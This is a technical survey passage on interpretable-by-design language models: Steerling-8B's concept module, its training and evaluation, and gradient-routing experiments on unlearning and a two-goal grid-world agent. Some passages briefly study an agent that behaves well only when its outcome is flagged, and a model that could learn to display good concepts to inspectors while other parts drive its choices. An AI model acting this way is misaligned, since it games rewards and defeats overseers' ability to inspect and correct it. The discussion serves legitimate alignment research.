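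*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) comes from the laboratory that built CB-LLM and covers models that process or generate images. A sparse autoencoder's features often lacked concepts that users wanted, so the researchers added named units for those concepts and removed features of little use. This improved steering by 14.5% on their measure. Retrofitting can therefore provide controls that a post-hoc search missed, but it still has to work with the representations that the original training produced.

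## Steerling-8B: a language model pretrained with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model of about 8 billion weights, with named concepts from the beginning, whereas Sun and colleagues added CB-LLM's concept layer to an existing language model. Steerling-8B also has far more named concepts, with 33,732 compared with at most 14 named units in each of CB-LLM's text generators.

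Guide Labs released the base model in February 2026 and promised in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users could trace any token the model writes to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand and to the training data. The company published a technical report in June. That month, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced an invitation-only platform running a version tuned to follow instructions. The company added test results for an instruction-tuned model to the report in August.

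Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens that were blanked out during training. It writes by starting with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly filling in the one it can predict with the most confidence until the block is full. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns how to represent a missing word, so a user can estimate how much a word in the prompt affected the output by comparing it with a blank. The output can be linked to training data only by searching for similar passages, and the company doesn't claim that those passages caused the output.

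### From documents to concept labels

No existing list of concepts covered a whole pretraining corpus, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. Atlas first cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model from Mistral then writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. The tags for one passage about a video game included "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral". This step produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates.

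Atlas next groups the tags into concepts. An embedding model and a clustering procedure sort them into 80,000 groups, which should put "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same group. The Mistral model rates how coherent each group is, and Atlas drops the roughly 17,000 that fail. The model then gives each remaining group a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. Merging concepts that mean nearly the same thing leaves about 33,600.

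Finally, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model to predict these concepts and ran it over 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. The company also added labels of its own, about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. That brings the total to 33,732 concepts.

The labels become less accurate at each step. The Mistral model rated their relevance to their chunks from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the smaller model's predictions on new text 2.94. So a typical label in Steerling-8B's training data was not quite "moderately present" in its chunk. Human raters scored the tags and merged concepts about 0.4 points higher than the Mistral model did, so these averages may be somewhat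 too low. But Guide Labs counts any rating of 2 or more as a success, which is lenient.

### What people thought of the names

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. For each concept c, the researchers listed the words w with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

which is how often the word appears in chunks with that concept, divided by how often it appears overall. If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

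Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without any names. They suggested names and rated whether each list formed a recognisable concept. They judged the lists recognisable in 55% of cases, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated several candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Candidate name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
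|---|---|
| Machine label from Atlas | 3.98 |
| Label written by another person | 3.50 |
| Label of a different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The machine labels did better than the human ones, and the low scores for the wrong labels show that the raters were not approving everything. But the test covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the library. It also compared names with word lists, so it can't show that Atlas attaches the names to the right passages, or that the units in the trained model respond to what their names describe.

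To evaluate the trained model, Guide Labs had a machine judge rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept makes most likely. The average rating was 3.77, where 3 means a partial match with significant noise and 4 means a good match with minor noise. Training does not directly reward this match.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B contains an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. The concept module sits between the last of these layers and the output layer, and splits the hidden state h of each token into three parts:

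h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds the results to get k̂. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings are learned during training. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û. For each token, the final version uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones.

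A token's logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, so it splits into the same three parts:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for token y and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up.

For example, suppose the hidden state has only two entries, (2.5, 2), and a candidate word, "olive", has weights (2, 1). Two named concepts and one unnamed concept are active.

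| Part | Activation × embedding | Result | Contribution to "olive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mediterranean cuisine" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Travel" | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Total | | (2.5, 2) | 7.0 |

Setting "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 3.6, to 3.4. Most post-hoc methods can only estimate such an effect.

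### Four losses and the gradual withdrawal of labels

Training adds up four losses with equal weight:

- The language-modelling loss measures how badly the model restores the blanked-out tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations of the named concepts with the labels from Atlas.
- The reconstruction loss pushes the unnamed part towards whatever the correct named part leaves over, so that little remains for the residual.
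- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, to stop both from carrying the same information.

The labels apply to whole chunks, but each token has its own activations. Training therefore combines the activations k_t of a concept across the blanked-out tokens of a chunk into one probability,

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.856. One high activation is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn for itself which tokens express the concept.

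Steerling-8B reached a concept loss of 0.002, which is close to what a module could achieve while ignoring the text. On new text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk, so a module that gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of roughly 0.0023. The loss is low mainly because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The concept loss also treats unlisted concepts as absent, although Atlas never checks that they are.

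Early in training, the predicted activations are unreliable, and using them from the start could also let the language-modelling loss cause leakage. So Guide Labs at first always replaced the predicted named part with one built from the Atlas labels. The company reduced this to half the time by the middle of pretraining, and to zero during mid-training, a shorter run that followed. The model moved from something like the independent training of the 2020 bottlenecks to using its own predictions, as it must when nobody supplies labels.

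The timing of label withdrawal affects how well names match tokens. In a trial with a backbone of 1.5 billion weights, the match scored about 2.6 when the labels were withdrawn completely during pretraining, and 3.7 when they were still substituted half the time. Language ability was the same in both cases, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

The unnamed concepts have no labels. For them, training substituted the exact remainder after subtracting the correct named part. It did this every time at first, half the time by the end of pretraining, and never in mid-training.

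### What the concepts cost

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. If the list of concepts stays fixed, the module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the transformer grows with the square of that length times the number of layers. The module made up 89% of the smallest test model, and Guide Labs expects it to fall below 1% in a frontier model, assuming the list doesn't grow. But the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept takes 8,192 weights in Steerling-8B, so a million would take about as many weights as the entire model has now.

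Guide Labs compared the base model with six open models of similar size. The average in the table covers seven benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
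| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The company says Steerling-8B is within about 10% of these models on average and estimates that they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scores 6 points below their average and 16 points below the best of them. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the math benchmark GSM8K, and the company deliberately added mathematics to the data during mid-training. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, slightly below both.

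The instruction-tuned version is further behind, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks compared with 45.4 for five instruction-tuned models of similar size. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in data, compute and training methods.

### How far the scaling evidence reaches

A fairer test is to train small models with and without the concept module on the same data. Guide Labs did this for both ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, which gave four designs. It trained each design in several sizes at each of four compute budgets.

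The compute budgets for models with concepts ran from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of 31, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. Those for ordinary models ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, a factor of 17. Yet Guide Labs says its results hold across three orders of magnitude for both left-to-right and diffusion models, and in June it wrote "more than three". The range is that wide only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the experiment. Steerling-8B is a single diffusion model, with no left-to-right counterpart and no ordinary version trained without concepts.

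Within the experiment, loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The exponent was −0.060 for ordinary left-to-right models and −0.070 for those with concepts. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. The difference probably arises because the smallest models with concepts consist mostly of the concept module and perform unusually badly for their size, as Guide Labs suggests. This makes the improvement look steeper, so the exponents are not good evidence that models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

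The company concludes that concepts impose a small, fixed penalty. The experiment shows no sign that the penalty grows with model size, but the distortion at small sizes makes it hard to tell what happens at large ones. Training an 8-billion-weight diffusion model on the same data without concepts would be a much more direct test.

The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. A curve with separate terms for model size and amount of data predicted a loss of 2.61; the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law predicted 2.25. This suggests that models with concepts scale predictably, although it doesn't show how much better an ordinary model would have been.

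Guide Labs makes the bolder claim that interpretability improves with scale. In the small models, all four of the company's measures improved with compute. Compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation (R²), depending on the measure, and treating model size and data separately raised this to 62–94%. The table compares forecasts from both approaches with the values Steerling-8B reached on three of the measures.

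| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the prediction from concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between names and tokens, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Results on the last two measures were close to both forecasts. On the first measure, Guide Labs stresses that the model did better than the forecast from compute. But it did much worse than the forecast from size and data, even though that curve had fitted the small diffusion models more closely. Several of the fitted curves level off only at the best value the measure can take, and the company says to treat that value as a bound, not a prediction. The evidence supports a trend among small models more than any particular level in a much larger one.

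### What went wrong in pretraining

Pretraining took 21 days on 320 graphics processors and ran to its planned end of 1.2 trillion tokens. Several problems had appeared by then.

The training procedure gradually increased the share of blanked-out tokens from around 20% to around 80%. In small trials, this schedule had looked slightly better than a constant one. In the full run, MMLU scores began to fall about halfway through, when the share passed 50%, and ended roughly a quarter below their peak. With most of a passage missing, the model had little context to learn from.

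The named and unnamed concepts also became entangled. The independence loss stayed near zero for two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs blames the heavy blanking combined with the withdrawal of the labels, which made the model rely more on its own predictions. This problem hadn't appeared in the small trials either.

Steering was unreliable too. The researchers steered towards a concept by adding its embedding to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen depth upwards. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The model had never encountered an added concept embedding during training and had not learned to respond to one.

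To suppress a concept, the researchers now subtract only its positive effects from the logits. Subtracting its full effect also raises the logits of tokens that the concept makes less likely. When they tried this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

### The repair and the steering scores

Mid-training used another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and without the bias towards heavy blanking. MMLU rose from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4. Guide Labs also extended the independence loss to cover the residual as well as the unnamed concepts, and raised the rate at which it dropped the residual during training from 10% to 30%, so the model had to rely more on the concepts.

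To train the model to respond to steering, the researchers inserted four short phases with labels for individual tokens. In these phases, they added a concept's embedding to the hidden state and applied two extra losses. One loss trained the concept's own unit to become active, and the other trained the model to give high probability to the words with the highest lift for that concept.

The test compared steering with prompting, which puts the concept's name and description before the text, on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 on how well written it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

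| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the repair | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Steering, before the repair | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the repair | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |
| Prompting, before the repair | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |

After the repair, steering worked about as well overall as prompting the unrepaired model. Steering made the concept more noticeable, but the text was considerably worse. The repair may have made the model better at following prompts too, in which case prompting would still work better than steering.

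The steering phases appear to help. In a shorter trial of 10 billion tokens, mid-training reached a combined score of 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them, while the benchmark results barely changed. However, the second extra loss trains the model to produce words associated with the concept, and the test measures whether the concept appears in the text. Success therefore shows that steering can change what the model writes about, but it is little evidence that steering could change how the model behaves.

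Mid-training reduced the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but the entanglement returned during instruction tuning, which raised the loss to 2.86, higher than at any point in pretraining. Guide Labs is not sure why, but one suggestion is that a user's question and the assistant's answer express quite different concepts. This makes the concepts harder to predict than in an ordinary document, where neighbouring chunks are usually alike.

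### What "routes through concepts" means

Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B inherently interpretable, and defines the term by five conditions that an explanation has to meet:

1. The variables it refers to take part in computing the output.
2. It predicts the effect of changing a variable before anyone makes the change.
3. The change is of a kind that the model encountered in training.
4. The names given to the variables describe them accurately.
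5. The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the other two concern meaning. A unit named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender could satisfy the first three and fail the fourth. Steering failed at first because it didn't meet the third condition.

The fifth condition quantifies the claim that predictions "route through" concepts. The researchers add the absolute values of the named and unnamed contributions to a logit, then divide by the total including the residual. The average for the base model is 0.876. In the "olive" example, the figure is (4.1 + 2.0)/7.0, or 0.87.

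But only 4.1 of that came from named concepts, a share of 0.59. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 6.0, the pooled figure would still be 0.87, though almost none of the prediction would have a human-readable explanation. Guide Labs reports the pooled figure but not the named share. In one of its trials, storing the unnamed concepts' embeddings more compactly, without changing the named ones, lowered the pooled figure from about 0.90 to about 0.80, which suggests that the unnamed concepts matter a good deal.

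Another weakness of the measure applies to named concepts too. A model chooses between tokens by the differences between their logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the concepts add 5 to the logits of both "olive" and "butter", while the residual adds 1 to "olive" and subtracts 1 from "butter". By this measure, the concepts account for 5/6 of each logit, or 0.83, even though the preference for "olive" comes entirely from the residual.

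An experiment by Guide Labs suggests that the model depends on the residual more than the company's software page implies by calling it a "small correction term". When the researchers removed the residual from a model with a backbone of 1.5 billion weights, the score on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Without a residual, the concepts account for 100% of every prediction by definition, but Guide Labs judged the loss of ability too great and kept the residual.

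Because the residual is defined as whatever remains, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. When nobody intervenes, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would receive if the concept module were removed from the trained model. In the bird classifiers of 2020, information could reach the answer only through the named units. Steerling-8B's module instead splits the hidden state into parts without changing it, although training has shaped that state to suit the split.

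The 32 layers below the module are as opaque as those of any other transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim otherwise. An explanation can show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the logit of "olive", but not how the model identified the passage as being about Mediterranean cooking. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unnamed concepts, so they don't affect these layers.

### Could the interpretability be only apparent?

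A forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Its writer sees the concept loss as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the method used to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce good inspection results, so Steerling-8B could display sensible concepts that have no causal effect on its decisions.

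The logit equation is a partial answer. The named concepts are terms in the sum that produces the output, so changing one while holding the others fixed must change the logits by a calculable amount. A separate display attached to the model wouldn't have this property.

The residual weakens this reply because it makes the sum exact whatever the activations are, even if they are random. Suppose the concept loss pushes the activation of "travel" in the example from 0.5 to 1, and the hidden state stays the same. The contribution of "travel" rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the residual's falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the logit of "olive" is still 7.0. "Travel" would look twice as important to a user, although the prediction is the same.

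The rest of the training discourages such empty explanations. It randomly drops the residual, and when it does, a misleading concept activation makes the prediction worse. This encourages the model to use its concepts but doesn't guarantee that it always does. The concepts' effects can be calculated from the equation, but only experiments can show whether those effects match the concepts' names.

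### An outside test on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept interventions could correct serious mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognised 51 of those hazards. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations best distinguished recognised hazards from missed ones of the same kind, and set those activations to new values.

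On the cases written by physicians, the best version of this intervention corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. The choice of concepts made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.84). Oddly, the best version suppressed the hazard concepts instead of raising them.

A post-hoc method did better on a different model. Basu and colleagues computed the average difference between Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states for recognised and missed hazards, then added a large multiple of that difference while the model wrote its answer. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

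The test has weaknesses as an assessment of Steerling-8B. The researchers describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% under medicine. They replaced concept activations directly, whereas the company's steering method adds embeddings in the layers below. They also appear to have generated Steerling-8B's answers with some randomness, so some answers may have changed by chance. Even so, setting named concepts by hand didn't help in the test with a kind of error that doctors would want to correct.

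### Eight labels for alignment

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B's concepts mostly describe what passages of training text are about. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and technology and the social sciences for 15% each.

Only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, and the company's account of the library doesn't name them. According to that account, a language model assigns these labels by choosing the categories relevant to each passage from a list. If one of the eight were deception, a scam email and a newspaper article about scams could both receive it, so a unit trained on such labels would represent a topic rather than a value.

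In its February announcement, Guide Labs suggested that controlling concepts could replace thousands of examples of safety training. The steering test doesn't support that yet, because it used randomly chosen concepts and measured only whether they appeared in fluent text.

The company also proposes basing rewards on concepts, so that reinforcement learning would shape which concepts a model uses to decide as well as what it says. This comes closer to placing a value in a model than anything in Steerling-8B does. It would also strengthen the forum critic's objection, because a model rewarded for showing the right concepts could learn to show them while the unnamed concepts and the residual determined its choice.

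## Gradient routing: the 2024 experiments on choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing, the other family of designs, controls which weights learn from which examples. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in October 2024 and tested it on small networks that handled digits, words, stories and virology. In another experiment, they used it to put an agent's two goals in separate modules.

### The masking rule

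Ordinary training works backwards from the loss L. For each number v inside the network, it adds up the effects that v has on the loss through every later number u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a weight α, which the engineer chooses for the training example i:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ_u αⁱ_(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v.

The tilde marks a derivative that the α values have altered. If every α is 1, the result is the ordinary gradient. If α is 0 for a link, no gradient from that example passes through the link to v or to the parameters beneath it. A value between 0 and 1 shrinks the gradient through that link, and a negative value reverses it. The set of α values for one example is its mask. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass and adds negligible computation.

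In an example network with only two weights, one unit multiplies the input x by w₁, another multiplies it by w₂, and the prediction is the sum. With x = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the prediction is 2 + 1 = 3. If the correct answer is 5, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Raising either weight by 1 raises the prediction by 2, so the derivative with respect to each weight is −4 × 2 = −8. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.05 under three different masks.

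| Mask for units 1 and 2 | New w₁ | New w₂ | New prediction | Prediction with unit 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (ordinary training) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| −0.75 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

With the mask of 0 and 1, everything the network learns from this example goes into unit 2. The negative mask also makes unit 1 worse at the example, so deleting unit 2 reduces the network's performance on it more.

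### A digit code in two halves

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other. To check the split, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct every digit from one half alone, without letting this training alter the code.

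The table shows the average pixel error of the decoder that read the half of the code meant for digits 5 to 9. The penalties discourage large numbers in the code and correlations between its halves.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| On 5–9 only, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
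| On 5–9 only, penalty on large numbers | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. This was hard to achieve because removing data doesn't remove an ability that the network can also learn from other data. The autoencoder in the third row had never seen those digits but could still encode them well, presumably because digits share strokes and curves.

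Routing needed the penalties to produce a split, but the fourth row shows that a penalty could produce most of the split without routing. Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" for digits and found it less clear-cut under other settings. They also split a classifier for photographs of 100 kinds of object. Its accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that routing was responsible.

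### One word and its neighbours

Cloud and colleagues assigned a meaning in advance to one entry of the hidden state in a language model with 20 layers and 303 million weights. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every entry of the hidden state except the first. All other words trained the model normally.

After training, the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights lined up with that entry. "California" came first. The top ten also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

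They could then steer the model by changing a single number. They added −30 to the entry after layer 10 and generated five texts, four of which mentioned California. One began "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." The fifth was about the nervous system. The entry represents a loosely defined topic, since the 300 closest tokens also include "China", "federal", "almonds" and "villain".

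### Forest stories and removable neurons

The most thorough experiment tried to remove a body of knowledge from a 28-million-weight model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data, whose effect was to be removable, consisted of every story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals. These made up 20% of the total. The other stories were the retain data. The method has three steps, which give it the name Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

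- Expand: add 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
- Route: train the model from scratch. On words typical of forest stories, let the new neurons learn normally, but weaken or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
- Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair some of the disruption.

The strength of the routing depends on the word. "Tree" occurs only in forest stories, so its mask for the original neurons is −0.75, as in the last row of the two-weight example. "Bird" is about four times as common in forest stories as in others, so its mask is about 0.27. "Room" trains all the neurons normally.

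Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with three alternatives. Data filtering, the usual standard of comparison, trains a new model without the labelled forest stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on forest stories and preserve them on other stories.

The third alternative, DEMix, also sets in advance where knowledge is stored. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced each MLP in a language model with several, called experts, one for each domain of text, such as law or medicine. During training, a document's label decides which expert processes it. In their smallest model, switching off a domain's expert raised the average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on the domain. They warned that switching off an expert doesn't guarantee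 full forgetting, because all domains share the attention modules. For the story experiment, Cloud and colleagues used two experts, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else.

When every forest story had a label, filtering was the method most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. RMU had raised the loss on forest stories the most, but retraining undid most of its effect. ERA was about as robust as RMU once the researchers adjusted for the general damage ERA had done to the model. Using RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

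The ranking of the methods changed when some forest stories were unlabelled and the training treated them as ordinary stories. ERA then raised the loss on forest stories more than any other method, including filtering, and was also the most robust. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, estimated these increases from the paper's graph. With half the forest stories labelled, the loss rose by about 0.5 with ERA and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labelled, it rose by about 0.25 with ERA and 0.15 with filtering.

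DEMix failed whenever labels were missing. Deleting its forest expert improved its predictions of forest stories, because the remaining expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories as well as the much larger set of other stories.

ERA also raised the loss on retain stories, and raised it more when it routed more data. Part of its lead over filtering may therefore come from the model getting worse in general. Routing did cause the effect, though, since deleting the same neurons from an otherwise identical model without routing made almost no difference.

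In samples from versions trained on more stories, the ERA model behaved differently from one that was merely ignorant of trees. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently about a character who was "very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob", while the ERA model's text became incoherent. Even in a story that began with a kind girl named Lily, the ERA model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word suggests that the negative masks had trained the remaining neurons to avoid "tree".

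Cloud and colleagues had worried about this explanation. In a preliminary measurement, the ERA model predicted the routed words in forest stories better than the filtered model did, and the other words worse. Suppressing the routed words can't account for that pattern, so it is probably not the main cause of the higher loss. But the ERA model still differs from a model that never learned about trees, because it writes broken sentences about them.

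### Virology at 0.7 billion weights

Cloud and colleagues next applied the method to a model with 0.7 billion weights, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and some texts on hazardous biology. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

After deleting those neurons, the researchers trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair it. They then retrained it on two virology samples for up to 20 steps to see how easily the knowledge would return. The table shows the loss at each stage.

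| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons harmed performance on ordinary text more than on virology, raising perplexity on ordinary text about sevenfold. Virology was worse affected only afterwards, when perplexity ended 20% above its starting level on virology and 3% above on ordinary text. The second row shows that the effect reached well beyond the routed tokens.

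The model had less chance to recover its performance on virology than on ordinary text, because the repair used 4,096 passages of ordinary text while the retraining repeated the same two virology samples. In reply to this objection, the researchers reported retraining the model on its original mixture of data, which included some virology. The loss on ordinary text returned almost to its starting level, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its starting level. This supports the claim that the routing had localised something specific to virology. It is less clear how much was removed, because the experiment had no filtered model for comparison and measured only how well the model predicted text.

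### An agent with two goals

The grid-world experiment concerns a network's goals. Each episode starts with the agent, a Diamond and a Ghost at random positions on a five-by-five grid. The agent is supposed to go to the Diamond. The episode ends when the agent reaches either the Diamond or the Ghost, or after 32 moves.

The training procedure often can't distinguish the Diamond from the Ghost when the agent reaches one of them. The program flags each independently with probability p, called the oversight level. A flag reveals which one the agent reached. Without a flag, the procedure records only that the agent reached one of them. The agent can see the flags, so it could learn to behave well only when someone can check. No reward function can prevent this, because it must give the same reward for an unflagged Ghost as for an unflagged Diamond.

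Cloud and colleagues scored finished agents by giving 1 for a Diamond and −1 for a Ghost, with less credit for longer paths. But while training the routed agent, they rewarded it equally for reaching either one. Its network has a Diamond expert E_D, a Ghost expert E_G and a gate Γ, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each situation s:

output(s) = Γ(s) · E_D(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) · E_G(s).

A final layer turns this output into probabilities for the four possible moves. When the agent reached a flagged Diamond, the procedure let only the Diamond expert learn from the reward and trained the gate to favour that expert. When the agent reached a flagged Ghost, the procedure did the same for the Ghost expert. Episodes without a label updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate at 1, which removed the Ghost expert's influence.

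They compared this agent with two others. One received −1 for reaching a flagged Ghost and 1 for reaching anything else. It learned to go to the Ghost whenever the Ghost was unflagged and closer than the Diamond. The other learned only from episodes with a known outcome. When the oversight level was below 40%, it never learned to take the shortest path to the Diamond, however long it trained.

At an oversight level of 1%, the routed agent outperformed both other agents. At 5%, it did about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. The researchers also trained an agent that broke the rules of the task by learning from a random sample of episodes with every outcome visible. At 10%, this agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but it finished with a score about 0.2 higher.

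The routed agent lost those points because it walked into the Ghost when the Ghost lay on the shortest path to the Diamond. Otherwise, it almost never headed for the Ghost. Deleting the Ghost expert had removed a tendency to seek Ghosts, but training had not taught the agent to avoid them.

The gate comes close to being a value, because changing it changes where the agent goes, even when neither the Diamond nor the Ghost has a flag. Anderson and colleagues' strategy-game agent also had a separate part for each kind of outcome, but it needed a separately labelled reward for each, while the routed agent needed labels for only a small share of its episodes.

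The setting is very simple. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies routing to the reinforcement learning of language models, calls it a toy and gives the network's size as 273,000 weights. There are two goals, the designers knew both in advance, and every label is correct. They also built a separate expert for each goal, and this design affected the result. When they fixed the gate to mix the experts equally, the experts specialised at first, but the difference between them faded. With a trained gate but no routing, the experts didn't specialise reliably.

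Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions to explain a further difficulty in larger systems. A capability is the processing that a behaviour requires, such as finding a path to the Ghost. A disposition determines whether the network uses that capability. In the grid world, each expert can contain both. In many real tasks, however, good and bad behaviours need the same capabilities. A security researcher and a criminal hacker both need hacking skills, for example, so deleting those skills from a network would also leave it unable to do security research.

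Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack would be easier to localise. But once developers delete it, the rest of the network has to take over in situations the deleted part used to control, and may behave incoherently there. Developers can't freely retrain the network to fix this, because retraining might change its dispositions again. The grid-world agent avoided the problem because the Diamond expert alone could already play well.

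### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute their results with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption, in which a region trained on labelled data also learns what the network would otherwise learn elsewhere from related, unlabelled data. They propose that this happens in three steps. Routing a limited set of examples creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help with similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the errors on those examples, so training does less to develop the same features in the rest of the network.

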